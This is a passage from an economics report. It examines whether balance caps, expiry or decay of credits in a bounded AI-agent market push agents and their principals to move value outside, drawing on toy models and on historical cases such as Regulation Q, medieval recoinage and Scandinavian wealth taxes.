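All four have to hold for the same participant. If they do, leak pressure is positive, meaning the participant would gain more by moving outside than the move would cost. Nobody appears to have watched AI agents choose between a limited market and an unlimited one, so the tests below rest on arithmetic and economic theory that was mostly written about money used by humans.

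The argument fails for most agents today because a limit would cost them almost nothing. Few sellers on x402 earn enough to reach any plausible cap, and a fast trader with a small buffer would lose about 0.025% of its spending to decay of 5% a month. The argument applies mainly to the minority of agents that earn a lot, save for months or buy large things.

### Who bears each loss

The saver bears the financing and saving losses. When the operator reissues decayed credits, the economy as a whole loses only because the saver's project is delayed. The saver also loses the credits, so it has a stronger reason to leave than the harm to the economy would suggest.

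Buyers and sellers share the loss from missed trades, so each side has less reason to leave than if it bore the whole loss. In Craig and Rocheteau's taxi example, a passenger deciding whether to hold cash counts only her half of the $20 gain.

When a cap limits security deposits, customers bear most of the loss because they recover less if a job goes wrong. The agent itself has little reason to leave, but it may have to follow customers who move their risky jobs to a venue where suppliers can post larger deposits.

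Less accurate prices hurt everyone who relies on them. When a cap held down the price of a bet on computing shortages, a firm that relied on that price missed a profitable chance to add capacity. The firm couldn't fix this by moving its own account, and if an outside market has a better price, the firm can read it without trading there. Distorted prices could therefore easily be the largest loss a limit causes and still give hardly anyone a reason to leave.

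The exception is a trader whose knowledge would have corrected the price. It alone bears the loss of its winnings, so, like the best-informed traders on PredictIt, it has the strongest reason to leave. When it leaves, the price becomes less accurate for everyone else.

Some losses are also easier than others to avoid by using an outside venue. A dollar account immediately solves a single agent's saving problem. Missed trades are harder to avoid because the agent needs its buyers and sellers to be outside too, though some of them always will be. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to deal with people and traditional businesses that use ordinary money, and they consider a completely sealed agent economy useless.

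### When a cap makes a participant leave

Suppose that being able to hold a balance of w credits is worth v(w) to a participant that wants that much. Under a cap it gets only v(B). Moving costs c, which covers fees, effort and any penalty, and the participant also gives up n, the benefit of trading with those who stay inside. It leaves when:

v(w) − v(B) > c + n

Suppose v is the square root function, so each extra credit is worth a little less than the one before. Let the cap be 10,000 credits, with c = 30 and n = 50, both in the same arbitrary units of value.

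A balance of 10,000 is then worth 100. A participant that wants 40,000 would get 200 outside, and the gain of 100 exceeds the total cost of 80, so it leaves. A participant that wants 25,000 would get 158, a gain of only 58, so it stays. Participants that want between 10,000 and 32,400 credits lose something to the cap but stay, and those that want more than 32,400 leave. The operator can't easily tell who is about to leave, because everyone who wants more than 10,000 has the same full account.

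The square root may understate the pressure to leave that large projects create. If an agent wants 40,000 credits for one purchase that it can't split, 10,000 credits may be worth nothing to it, in which case it would gain up to 200 by leaving.

A participant may also be able to leave in part. The one that wants 25,000 credits could keep 10,000 inside and the other 15,000 in dollars. It could still trade with everyone inside, so it would lose none of n. Its gain of 58 would then only have to exceed the moving cost of 30, which lowers the dividing line to 16,900 credits. With open exchange, a capped economy would therefore lose savings well before it lost customers. The full condition applies when a participant has to choose between trading inside and saving outside, for example because the operator closes the accounts of those who keep savings elsewhere.

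### How departures can trigger more departures

The benefit of trading inside depends on who is still there. Suppose the participant that wanted 40,000 credits was an important trading partner, and n falls from 50 to 20 when it and a few others leave. The participant that wants 25,000 now gives up only 50 by leaving, less than its gain of 58, so it leaves too, even though the cap and its own needs haven't changed.

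*Cryptocurrencies, Network Effects, and Switching Costs* (Luther, 2013) describes a similar model that the economists Dowd and Greenaway published in 1993. Each user of a currency gets a fixed benefit from it and a further benefit that grows with the number of other users. Switching to a new currency has a one-off cost. If that cost is low enough, a user switches whatever others do, and if it is high enough, the user stays whatever others do. In between, the decision depends on what the user expects others to do. Users as a group may then stay with the worse currency (excess inertia) or abandon one they would have done better to keep (excess momentum).

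In the example above, the participant that wants 40,000 leaves regardless of what it expects, while the one that wants 25,000 is in the uncertain range. Even a participant that never needs more than 10,000 credits could leave. If everyone else had moved, and trading with them were worth 50, it would pay 30 to follow them.

Luther thinks excess momentum is unlikely among people, because they judge what others will accept by what others have accepted before. That habit would protect an established agent currency, but it works against a new one because agents already settle nearly all x402 payments in a token that tracks the dollar. Luther concludes that cryptocurrencies are unlikely to gain wide acceptance without serious monetary instability or government support. An operator might still get agents to accept a new currency by being the only seller of something they need, as Mirage was for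 its sensors.

Departures can also stop by themselves. *Knife-Edge or Plateau* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2003) shows that two competing markets of quite different sizes can last side by side when buyers and sellers are different people. In many other models everyone prefers the larger market, so the slightest imbalance empties the smaller one. Here, a seller that moves to the larger market finds more buyers but also adds to the competition among sellers. As markets grow, the advantage of size and the disadvantage of added competition shrink at the same rate, so the competition still matters in a large market. The smaller market collapses only below a critical size.

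If both markets have the same mix of buyers and sellers, their conditions imply that the smaller one needs at least this share of the traders:

1/(2 + ρ)

Here ρ is the strength of crowding relative to the advantage of size. If the two are equally strong, the smaller market can survive with a third of the traders. If crowding is half as strong as the advantage of size, the smaller market needs 40%. Ellison and Fudenberg give the example of American upholstered furniture factories. Of the 219 large plants, 74 were in North Carolina, 52 in Mississippi and 27 in California, while 19 states had none. Several centres coexisted, but many places had fallen below the threshold.

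The effect of a departure from a capped market depends on who leaves. If a successful seller leaves because it can't keep its earnings, its rivals may pick up its customers and have more reason to stay. If an agent that was saving for a large project leaves, the remaining sellers lose a buyer. A cap would drive out both kinds of agent, and a chain of departures is more likely if most of those leaving are buyers. The model can't be used to estimate how likely a chain is, because its two markets have the same rules, while a cap makes one market worse for large holders whatever that market's size.

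### When decay makes it worth storing value outside

An agent facing decay can convert credits into dollars and buy them back when it has something to pay for. If it stores value outside for h periods, this pays when the round-trip cost, as a share of the amount moved, is below:

1 − (1 − δ)^h

For six months of decay at 5% a month, the highest round-trip cost worth paying is 26%. The table gives this limit for other cases, assuming that the dollar price of a credit doesn't change and the dollars earn no interest.

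| Months outside | Decay of 1% a month | Decay of 5% a month | Decay of 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |

If credits decay by 5% a month and moving them out and back costs 2%, an agent gains by storing credits outside for more than about 12 days. Agents would therefore move their savings out long before the credits they use for daily trade. If the round trip cost only 0.1% and decay accrued continuously, they would gain after about 14 hours, and might even move out some of the credits they keep for daily trade.

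Central banks face the same problem with negative interest rates, since people can escape them by withdrawing cash. Storing and insuring cash costs money, so rates can go slightly below zero before people switch to it. Buiter's *The new normal should be cashless* puts the limit at probably around −0.75% a year, a level that official rates in Denmark and Switzerland reached. Decay of 5% a month takes that much in less than five days, and digital dollars need no physical storage. Buiter's figure is an estimate for people and banks, but it suggests that an operator with a high decay rate couldn't rely on the inconvenience of moving money to keep agents from leaving.

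When removed credits are reissued equally, storing value outside the economy is more attractive than leaving it altogether. A participant can keep a nearly empty account, collect its full share of the removed credits and hold its savings in dollars. If many participants did this, accounts would hold little to charge, and there would be few credits to share out.

The effects can outlast the decay rate that caused them. *Hysteresis in a simple model of currency substitution* (Uribe, 1997) models a country where people can pay in pesos or dollars. Inflation erodes pesos, while paying in dollars has a transaction cost that varies by good. People use dollars for goods whose transaction cost is lower than inflation. This cost falls for everyone as the country gains experience with dollars, and that experience gradually fades if people stop using them.

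Only pesos circulate at low inflation, while dollars circulate alongside them at high inflation. At rates in between, either outcome can last, depending on how much experience people already have with dollars. A temporary rise in inflation can therefore permanently change how people pay.

In a simplified version for agents, suppose an agent holds credits for a month before spending them, and decay is 5% a month. Paying in dollars instead costs 8% extra when few sellers take them and 3% when most do. If everyone starts with credits, everyone keeps using them. If the operator then raises decay to 10% for a year, agents switch to dollars, more sellers accept them, and the extra cost falls to 3%. When decay returns to 5%, dollars are still cheaper, so agents have no reason to return to credits unless the operator cuts decay below 3%.

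In Uribe's model this is most likely when shared experience with dollars greatly reduces the cost of using them and fades slowly. Software that a seller has written to accept dollars loses little of its usefulness over time. *Dollarization Hysteresis and Network Externalities*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that daily loan records from an informal credit market in Bolivia were consistent with network effects of this kind. Its results imply that a credible promise to stabilise the exchange rate would not be enough to bring people back to the local currency.

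Uribe also describes a model by Guidotti and Rodríguez in which switching currencies is costly and nobody switches while inflation stays within a certain band. Small or brief changes in a decay rate might therefore have no effect.

### Keynes's objection to Gesell

Gesell's tax on money would have required people to keep buying stamps for the banknotes they held. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, thought the idea behind the tax was sound but saw a difficulty. People value money partly because they can spend it at any moment, and many other assets have some of the same advantage. If banknotes lost this advantage, he wrote, "a long series of substitutes would step into their shoes", including bank deposits, loans repayable on demand, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals.

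In an agent economy, some substitutes for holding credits would be inside the operator's market and others outside. Inside it, an agent could prepay for computing, buy data to resell, or lend its credits to another agent. The value would stay in the market, and the operator might even welcome the loans because they help pay for large projects. It would be less happy for agents to stockpile computing or accept vouchers for it as payment, because they would then have a second currency that didn't decay. The limit on balances would have little effect, even though no value had left the market.

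The operator can at least make rules about assets in its own market, much as Gesell planned to nationalise land, which Keynes thought people had sometimes craved as a store of wealth. But the operator has no such power over dollars.

Anwar (2020), in *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest*, argues that Keynes was mistaken about the defects in Gesell's plan. Anwar (2026), in *Theories of Interest and their relation to the Gesell-Keynes Theory*, explains that people hold money both to make payments and to save. A charge on holding money stops people from saving in it, but they will still hold what they need for payments, even if lending it would earn more. Gesell intended the charge to move savings into other assets.

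This reply works better for a country than for an agent economy. Anwar assumes that the charge leaves payment balances alone, whereas the research on inflation suggests that people economise on those too. More importantly, Gesell wanted savings to move into productive capital such as machines and buildings. If an agent's savings move into its principal's bank account instead, the movement of savings that vindicates Gesell is what an operator trying to keep value inside the economy wants to prevent. An operator that allows exchange and only wants balances to stay small could accept it.

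A separate reply to Keynes comes from the debate over negative interest rates. The economist John Cochrane suggested that people could escape a rate of −5% by prepaying taxes and bills or buying gift cards. Kimball, in *How Negative Interest Rates Prevail in Market Equilibrium*, gives three reasons why such substitutes have limits:

- A company that stores customers' money at full value while other rates are negative loses by it, and will soon stop or ration the offer.
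- An asset whose price can move, such as gold, either becomes too expensive to be a good escape or carries a risk of loss.
- Some substitutes are too small. Kimball estimates that Americans could shelter less than 17% of a year's GDP by paying taxes early, while private holders of US government debt had 88% to protect.

These limits would restrain substitutes inside an agent economy. If agents bought prepaid computing to get rid of decaying credits, for instance, a vendor that couldn't spend the credits quickly would raise its price. But the limits would do little to restrain a move into dollars, because all the savings in an agent economy could go into dollars without affecting the dollar's value. Kimball also makes an exception for foreign assets when the exchange rate is credibly fixed, and an operator creates that exception if it promises to redeem credits for a fixed number of dollars.

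If the price of a credit floats instead, an agent can sell its credits only to someone who wants them. The credits stay in the economy, but their price falls until the remaining holders want no more than they need for payments. Early sellers avoid the loss, which falls on those who sell later. *A Model of Cryptocurrencies* shows that the market for a platform's own token can break down, because users benefit from one another's presence and the token's price affects who joins. Expected future losses make this worse by lowering the token's resale value. In the model those losses come from attacks on the system, but users can also foresee losses from decay.

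### Limits also reduce what can escape

The opposing argument is that a limit makes leaks smaller and less tempting. If N participants may each hold at most B credits, a breach of the boundary can't release more than N × B. If defeating the operator's controls would cost 1.2 million credits, a breach would be profitable if the economy held 1.3 million but not if it held 1.1 million. Tomašev and colleagues add that insulation depends partly on the share of all economic activity that passes through the agent economy.

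One example can include both effects. Suppose a market has 100 participants. Eighty want to hold 5,000 credits each, 15 want 25,000 each, and five want 100,000 each. Each participant values a balance by the square-root rule, loses 30 by moving, and gains 50 from trading inside the market, however many others leave. Each has to choose one market, and those who leave hold their full balance outside.

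| Cap | Who leaves | Total held inside | Total held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 1,275,000 | 0 |
| 60,000 | Nobody | 1,075,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | The five largest | 550,000 | 500,000 |
| 2,500 | The 20 largest | 200,000 | 875,000 |

The 60,000 cap reduces what a breach could release by enough to make the 1.2-million-credit attempt unprofitable. It drives nobody out, because the five largest participants lose less from the cap than they would by leaving.

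The 10,000 cap is a harder choice. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a breach that releases everything inside. The average loss is 107,500 credits a year under the 60,000 cap and 55,000 under the 10,000 cap. The tighter cap lowers the average loss by 52,500 credits a year, but 500,000 credits are certain to leave. That is worthwhile only if the operator thinks a credit held outside does at most about a tenth as much harm as one released in a breach.

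An operator could reasonably think so if the five participants move their money into an ordinary bank, where existing rules apply. That view would be much harder to justify if they join another agent market with no safeguards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) warns that careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks add cost and delay. It suggests safety certificates that let an agent charge more. If a certificate were valid only inside the bounded market, it would raise n and give participants another reason to stay.

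Decay also reduces the total held inside the economy, but partly because agents move their savings into dollars to avoid the charge. Those savings are safe from a breach only because they are no longer in the economy.

### When incomes grow and the cap stays fixed

A cap that drives nobody out at first may drive some agents out later, because agents that earn more will usually want larger balances. Suppose the balances they want double every year while the cap stays at 10,000 credits, with c and n still at 30 and 50. The participant that wants 25,000 at the start passes the dividing line of 32,400 and leaves after about four and a half months. One that wants 5,000 at the start reaches the cap after a year and leaves after 2.7 years. If the balances they want grew by 20% a year instead, the first would leave after about 17 months and the second after about ten years.

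Trading inside might also become more valuable. If n grew in proportion to the square root of income, the participant that started at 5,000 would stay for 5.3 years rather than 2.7. But a fixed cap also limits n, since no participant can make a single payment of more than 10,000 credits, however much it earns. Falling prices would help more. If a credit bought twice as much computing each year, agents could do more work without wanting larger balances.

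A breach can release no more than N × B, but the benefit of that limit doesn't grow with incomes. As agents earn more, N × B becomes a smaller share of what they own, and they hold the rest where the operator's rules don't apply.

Decay and expiry don't tighten in this way, because an agent's maximum balance under them rises with the amount it saves. Growth can still increase leak pressure under decay if moving credits has a flat fee. A fee of 100 credits per round trip is 10% of a 1,000-credit balance, so at 5% monthly decay the agent gains only after storing its savings outside for just over two months. With 100,000 credits, the same fee is 0.1%, and the agent gains within a day.

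## Evidence on flight from capped or taxed money

Governments have often capped or taxed people's money, so there is some evidence on whether holders leave when they would gain by leaving. Three cases are well documented: ceilings on bank interest in the United States, medieval coins that rulers cancelled every few years, and wealth taxes in Scandinavia and Switzerland. The cases differ in how much people lost by staying, how easily they could reach an alternative, how much moved, and what else could explain the movement.

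### Ceilings on bank interest

In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and told the Federal Reserve to set maximum rates for savings deposits. The Fed's rule was called Regulation Q. Many people blamed the Great Depression partly on banks that had offered high rates to attract deposits and made risky investments to cover the interest. Because the rule limited the interest on balances and not their size, it affected savers more like decay than a cap.

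Regulation Q, the U.S. cap on bank deposit interest, cost savers almost nothing for about 30 years. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) reports that Treasury bills paid less than 0.25% in 1936 and 1.75% in 1955, while banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5%. The Fed kept raising the ceiling, but market rates often exceeded it. *A Brief History of Money Market Investments*, a page from the deposit-services company American Deposits, puts the cap at 5.25% in 1980, when short-term Treasuries paid 12%. A saver with $10,000 in the bank then gave up $675 a year, about the same as decay of 0.5% a month.

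By then, savers could switch to money market funds, which pool people's money, buy Treasury bills and other short-term debt, and pass on the interest. Savers could withdraw at any time, and each share normally stayed at $1. The first fund opened in 1972, and from 1974 some funds let savers write cheques. Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025) counts 36 funds in 1975, 90 in 1980 and 649 in 1990, and reports that banks and savings institutions sometimes lost substantial amounts to them in the 1970s.

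The number of funds is a poor measure of how much money left because of the ceiling. Most of the growth came after 1980, by which time Congress had voted to phase the ceilings out, and from 1982 banks could pay market rates on a new type of account. Some savers probably liked the funds for other reasons, such as spreading their money across many borrowers. Others may have stayed because they were used to them, much as people in Uribe's model keep using dollars after inflation falls. The funds were still large more than two decades after the savings ceilings ended. Investors withdrew over $400 billion from one class of them in the run of September 2008.

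An earlier episode ties the movement of money more closely to the rules. In late 1965 the Fed raised the interest-rate ceiling for commercial banks. Many large banks immediately raised their rates to the new maximum and drew money away from savings banks and savings and loan associations, which financed much of the country's housing. Mortgage credit ran short in 1966. Fed officials had not expected so many banks to raise rates at once, or the other lenders to have so much trouble competing. In September Congress extended the ceilings to the savings institutions but let them pay slightly more than commercial banks.

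Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, used records of individual banks from 1959 onwards and found that their lending growth fell sharply when ceilings on deposit interest rates were binding. This is consistent with banks losing deposits, but the evidence is indirect because the ceilings were binding when interest rates were high, and high rates also discourage borrowing.

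Large depositors could also use Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits at banks outside the United States. The Boston Fed (2001) traces that market to the mid-1950s, when Soviet banks feared that the US government would seize their dollars. Treasury bills still paid less than the savings ceiling then, so the ceiling can't explain how the market began. The market grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because US ceilings and reserve requirements did not apply there. Agents could use digital dollars to avoid limits in the same way, since people created them for other purposes and nearly all x402 payments already use them.

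Much of the response to Regulation Q took place within banks, which sold cheque services below cost, gave depositors toasters and umbrellas, and made it easy to shift money between savings and demand deposits. Savings banks offered interest-bearing accounts that worked much like current accounts. These substitutes help explain why the ban on interest on demand deposits lasted until 2011. By then it affected only businesses, and banks had found other ways to compensate them.

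The ceilings on savings ended earlier because they had become unfair. Regulators had set looser limits for large deposits because large depositors could most easily move their money, which left small savers with the worst rates. President Carter called for repeal on those grounds in 1979, and Congress voted for it in 1980. From March to July 1980, the Fed also tried to make money funds less attractive. As part of a programme against inflation, it required the funds to deposit with it 15% of any growth in their assets, at no interest. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, later asked for permanent reserve requirements on the funds, but Congress refused.

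Even after money had moved from banks to money market funds, the Fed had to make emergency loans to support the funds when investors ran on them in 2008 and again in 2020. Likewise, if participants leave an operator's market for one with looser rules, a crash there could still harm the operator's market.

### Coins that expired

Medieval rulers charged people far more for holding money, and did so for much longer. Between about 1000 and 1300, mints across much of central, northern and eastern Europe regularly declared their coins invalid and exchanged them for new ones for a fee announced in advance. *Renovatio Monetae* (Svensson and Westermark, 2020) treats the practice as an early form of Gesell's tax on money. The table converts some of the paper's figures into monthly decay.

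| Place | Exchange | How often | Equivalent monthly decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg | 4 old coins for 3 new | Twice a year | 4.7% |
| Many other German mints | 4 for 3 | Once a year | 2.4% |
| Denmark | 3 for 2 | Mostly once a year | 3.3% |
| Prussia under the Teutonic Order | 7 for 6 | Every ten years | 0.1% |

Decay of 5% a month is therefore only slightly more than some medieval towns paid. Decay is charged every month, but the medieval fee was due only on the exchange date, so anyone who had spent their coins by then avoided it. This made the coins less costly to hold than the table suggests.

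Instead of current coin, people could use old coins, foreign coins or barter. Rulers couldn't remove the first two, but they could make them hard to use. They changed the design with each issue so that anyone could recognise an invalid coin. Officials confiscated old coins found in trade and could impose severe penalties. Taxes, rents and fines had to be paid in current coin. Svensson and Westermark (2020), in *Seigniorage through periodic recoinage*, add that the exchange of old coins for new often took place just before an important fair or the date of an annual tax, when people needed valid money anyway.

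Bans on old and foreign coins were usually enforced only inside the town. A thirteenth-century document from Erfurt allowed only current local coins there but let people trade with old and foreign ones outside. Holding old coins was mostly legal everywhere, and German city laws barred judges and mint masters from searching homes for them.

In Svensson and Westermark's model, people hand in their old coins if the fee is low enough, the time between exchanges is long enough and the risk of a penalty for using old coins is high enough. The time matters because the longer an issue lasts, the more often each coin changes hands and the riskier it is to keep an old one. As a simplified example, suppose the fee is 25% and officials confiscate an old coin in one payment out of 20. An old coin that will change hands five times before the next exchange has a 77% chance of escaping confiscation, so keeping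 it is better than handing it in for three-quarters of a new one. If it will change hands six times, the chance is under 74%, and handing it in is better.

By this reasoning, agents that spend their credits quickly would be easy to police. If a credit changed hands a thousand times between exchanges, a 25% fee would be worth paying even if the operator caught only one invalid payment in 3,000. An operator that runs the ledger can block every invalid payment in credits, but it can't block payments in dollars.

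The best evidence on compliance comes from coin hoards that people hid and never recovered. In England the exchange came every six years from 973 to 1035, and 86.5% of the coins in hoards from that period belong to the latest issue. From 1035 to 1125 it came every two or three years, and the share fell to 54.3%. Nearly a third of the later coins had missed at least three exchanges. The English fee is uncertain, but if it was 25% throughout, the annual cost of holding coins rose from about 5% to between 9% and 13%. German hoards from the period of frequent exchanges usually contain many old issues and many foreign coins.

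Hoards are savings, however, so they are weak evidence of what people used in shops. A town's market could have run entirely on valid coins while its residents kept old silver at home. This would match Anwar's argument that a charge on money drives out savings but leaves the balances people need for payments. Written complaints about the charge survive, but there are almost no usable records of prices or of which coins people spent.

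Periodic recoinage lasted for 150 to 200 years in many places, and Svensson and Westermark give two accounts of why it ended. *Renovatio Monetae* gives the main cause as rulers' need for more revenue than recoinage could raise, which led them to switch to long-lived coins. In its model, a rise in the cost of barter brings more trade into the market and makes recoinage more profitable, so people's alternatives do not explain why the system ended. The shorter article emphasises trade. In the late thirteenth century, towns needed many more coins, merchants increasingly used coins such as groschens that were valid across regions, and authorities found it harder to keep other money out. Much of Europe abandoned recoinage between 1290 and 1320.

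The second account is closer to flight from taxed money, though it doesn't explain England, which had given up periodic recoinage by about 1125, or Austria, which kept annual exchanges until about 1400. An operator that starts with a small, self-contained market still faces a similar risk. As its agents trade more with outsiders, outside money becomes more useful to them, and a decay rate they once accepted becomes harder to enforce.

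### People, assets and tax returns

Wealth taxes are usually much lower than these charges, and their records are much better. With those records, researchers can separate three responses that can look alike in the total. People can move, move their assets, or change what they tell the tax authority.

Sweden charged 1.5% a year on wealth above a threshold until a new government unexpectedly abolished the tax in January 2007. Because of exemptions, the richest 2% of households paid an average of about 0.5% of their net wealth. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) compared households affected by the repeal with unaffected ones, and found that the repeal cut the emigration rate of wealthy people by about 30%.

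That change is large relative to a very low base. Only about 0.2% of people in the top tenth of the wealth distribution left each year, and slightly more arrived. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top rate by one percentage point would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. They found similar responses to two Danish reforms, even though Denmark taxed business assets in full and Sweden exempted most of them.

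A year after wealthy people left Sweden, the taxable wealth they reported there had fallen by 94%. They tended to sell their homes, but most kept some financial assets in the country, and those who did held only about 15% less in the long run. Swedish law still taxed non-residents on what they owned in Sweden, but the authorities enforced this weakly. Reported taxable wealth therefore fell by far more than the amount that actually left the country. Around 40% of those who left returned within five years.

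Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for each extra dollar a wealth tax raises, governments lose 22 cents to migration and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or evade it. An operator that watched only for closed accounts could miss most of the response.

In 2022, a new government in Norway raised the wealth tax from 0.85% to 0.95%, and to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner (about $2 million). *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) found that among households with more than 100 million kroner, the share leaving the country each year rose from 0.2% to over 2%. The share did not change significantly among households with 15 to 25 million, whose average tax rate hardly moved.

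An increase of at most a quarter of a percentage point seems too small to cause this by itself. The tax on dividends also rose that year, from 31.64% to 35.2%, and the people who left got three-quarters of their income from dividends, compared with half for similar people who stayed. Some may also have expected further increases. Switzerland was an unusually easy destination because its treaty with Norway ended their Norwegian tax liability on the day they moved, instead of after the usual three years.

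Blandhol's data end in 2022, so they can't show whether departures stayed high or people who would have left later all went at once. The long-run estimates depend heavily on which of these happened. In Blandhol's model, wealth tax revenue eventually falls by more than 80%, mostly because of tax flight. Total output falls by only 1.3%, because many owners keep running their Norwegian firms from abroad. The Scandinavian estimates of Jakobsen and colleagues imply a far smaller loss of revenue. The response to a limit probably depends on how easy it is to leave at the time, as the leaving condition would predict.

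Swiss cantons set their own wealth taxes, and moving between them is easy. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* by Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022) found that a cut of one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. To find out why, they studied Lucerne, which halved its tax in 2009, and compared it with Bern, which cut its tax by only about 14%. They divided the extra reported wealth in Lucerne as follows:

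| Source of the increase | Share |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers moving in or staying | 24% |
| Higher house prices | 21% |
| More saving, including the lower tax itself | Up to 6% |
| Financial assets of people who did not move | 49% |

The last row probably reflects mostly a change in reporting. Swiss banks don't report their customers' holdings to the tax authority, so taxpayers can leave assets off their returns. Extra saving was too small to explain the increase, and earnings did not respond to the tax, so Brülhart and colleagues infer that many people began declaring money they already had, though they didn't observe the hidden assets directly. Higher house prices are not flight either, since existing homes can rise in value without anyone bringing in wealth.

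In an agent economy, principals closing their agents' accounts would be the equivalent of people moving away, and agents converting credits into dollars would be the equivalent of people moving their assets. Because the operator's ledger records every balance, agents couldn't misreport their credits the way Swiss taxpayers can misreport their shares. Principals could still evade a cap by hiding which accounts they own.

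### Why some of the heaviest charges lasted

The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much moved.

| Case | Approximate annual cost of staying | Way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US savings ceiling, 1980 | 6.75 percentage points of interest | Legal, cheap and open to small savers | Money funds spread, and Congress repealed the ceiling |
| Annual recoinage in Germany | 25% | Old and foreign coins, illegal in town markets | People hoarded old coins, but the system lasted well over a century |
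| Swedish wealth tax | 0.5% on average for the richest 2% | Leaving home and country | A fraction of 1% left each year |
| Norwegian tax rise, 2022 | Up to 0.25 points more, plus a dividend tax rise | Leaving home, with quick relief in Switzerland | Departures of the very rich rose about tenfold |

German coin users paid by far the most, and although they could avoid the fee on their savings, they still needed valid coins in town. American savers lost much less, but they had little reason to leave their savings in a bank once they had a cheque-writing account that paid market rates. A limit can hold for a long time if the alternative is costly, illegal or of little use for payments.

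Germany's regional currencies lasted alongside the euro because people kept so little money in them. Slightly negative interest rates did not cause mass withdrawals from banks because cash is costly to store. The Austrian town of Wörgl stopped using its decaying notes in 1933 because the central bank banned them. Caps on mobile-money accounts and proposed caps on holdings of central bank digital currencies leave people free to keep larger sums in banks, so some movement of money into banks is intended. Game companies often forbid players to sell game currencies for dollars, but players do it anyway.

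These comparisons are loose because hoards, fund counts and migration rates measure different things. A limit that failed within a few months would also leave fewer records than one that lasted for generations, so long-lived systems may seem more typical than they were.

### How agents differ from savers and taxpayers

A rich Norwegian who moves to Switzerland gives up a home and perhaps friends. According to the newspaper Ara, *But Switzerland's boring* found that rich people often preferred paying more tax to moving. An agent has no such attachments, and software can do much of the work of moving.

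*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides switching costs into two kinds. The first comes from tasks that agents can increasingly do from start to finish, such as transferring records from one bank or payroll system to another and testing that everything works. The second comes from coordinating with other users, which is harder to automate. Platforms can try to block agents with usage limits and terms of service, but agents can imitate the clicks and pauses of human users.

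In the earlier leaving condition, automation would reduce the moving cost c but not n, the benefit of trading with those who remain. With a cap of 10,000 credits, c at 30 and n at 50, participants leave if they want more than 32,400 credits. If c fell to zero, that threshold would drop to 22,500. For participants who can keep an account inside and store the surplus outside, the threshold would fall proportionally further, from 16,900 to 10,000, so everyone the cap restricts would use the outside venue.

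Copying makes this kind of partial exit easier, because a principal can run one copy of an agent in each market, while a person is resident for tax purposes in either Norway or Switzerland. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes marketplaces such as ClawGig and ClawTasks, where agents can find paid work. New agents can enter cheaply, and their owners can replicate them and run them around the clock. According to the same paper, clients have trouble recognising a capable agent until it has a substantial work history. A copy in a new market has the original's abilities but lacks its reputation unless that market accepts outside records.

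Easy switching also makes it easier to return. Four in ten wealthy Swedish emigrants came back within five years, and an agent could come back within a minute of the operator raising a cap. Agents might therefore leave more often than people do but cause less lasting harm, as long as their customers hadn't also changed how they pay.

Other features would keep agents from leaving. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers an agent that controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its model calls, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. Even this agent depends on a particular host or on an account that requires proof of identity, and whoever controls the host can shut it down regardless of its balance. If the operator is also the host, an agent can't simply take its credits and leave. The agent's principal decides whether it moves, and may not notice a loss of a few dollars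 a month.

The identity checks that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make it harder to get around a cap or to return after breaking the rules, but only inside the operator's own market. The operator can't see a principal's dollar account unless a bank or wallet company discloses it, much as Swiss tax authorities normally can't see bank balances.

Control of access matters more, and an operator could resemble a medieval town in this respect. If agents need credits to reach valuable customers or buy essential computing, they have to hold some, however fast the credits decay. They would still try to keep their savings elsewhere. An agent with no outside account can't do this by itself, but most of today's agents start with dollar wallets, which an operator would have to persuade them to give up.

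*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) examines the related power of platforms that supply agents with identity, customers and a place to run. Once developers have built agents for a platform, it can raise fees, send them less work or restrict their data. Much of the harm falls on the platform, because it completes fewer tasks and earns less in future fees. In the paper's model, letting developers take their agents elsewhere can be worthwhile if it encourages enough new investment to cover the costs, including leakage.

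A balance limit imposed after developers have committed themselves could have the same effect. Few of them might leave, since they would lose what they had built, but new developers might never come. Swedish data suggest that arrivals can matter too. For a given cut in the wealth tax, the rate at which wealthy people moved in rose by a little under a third as much as the rate at which they moved out fell. A count of departures would miss agents whose principals chose to launch them elsewhere.

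### No known case among AI agents

There appears to be no published case of an AI agent, or its principal, leaving a venue because of a limit on balances. This is only weak evidence that limits are harmless, because hardly any agents have faced one. The claim that agents would leave faster than people is therefore an untested prediction based on how easily they can switch venues.

An operator could test for flight directly. Suppose every principal starts with a cap of 10,000 credits, and the operator raises the cap to 20,000 for a randomly chosen half. The operator could then compare the two groups by how many credits they convert into dollars, how many accounts they close, and how many new accounts belong to existing owners. Those figures would separate the three responses that are hard to tell apart in the tax data. The operator would have to assign caps by principal rather than by agent,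 because otherwise a firm could move its credits to whichever of its agents had the higher cap.

The test would probably understate a chain of departures because the two groups trade with each other. When an agent with the lower cap leaves, agents with the higher cap also lose a trading partner, and some of them may leave too. Running the test in several separate markets, each with a single cap, would avoid this problem but need many more participants.

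## Rules that reduce the losses, and what they give up

An operator that sees participants leaving may do better to loosen its limit only where it causes the largest losses, rather than for everyone. Where those losses occur depends on the rule.

| Loss | Balance cap | Expiry | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for large projects | Impossible alone above the cap | Impossible alone above monthly saving × life of a credit | Slower and dearer, then impossible above monthly saving ÷ δ |
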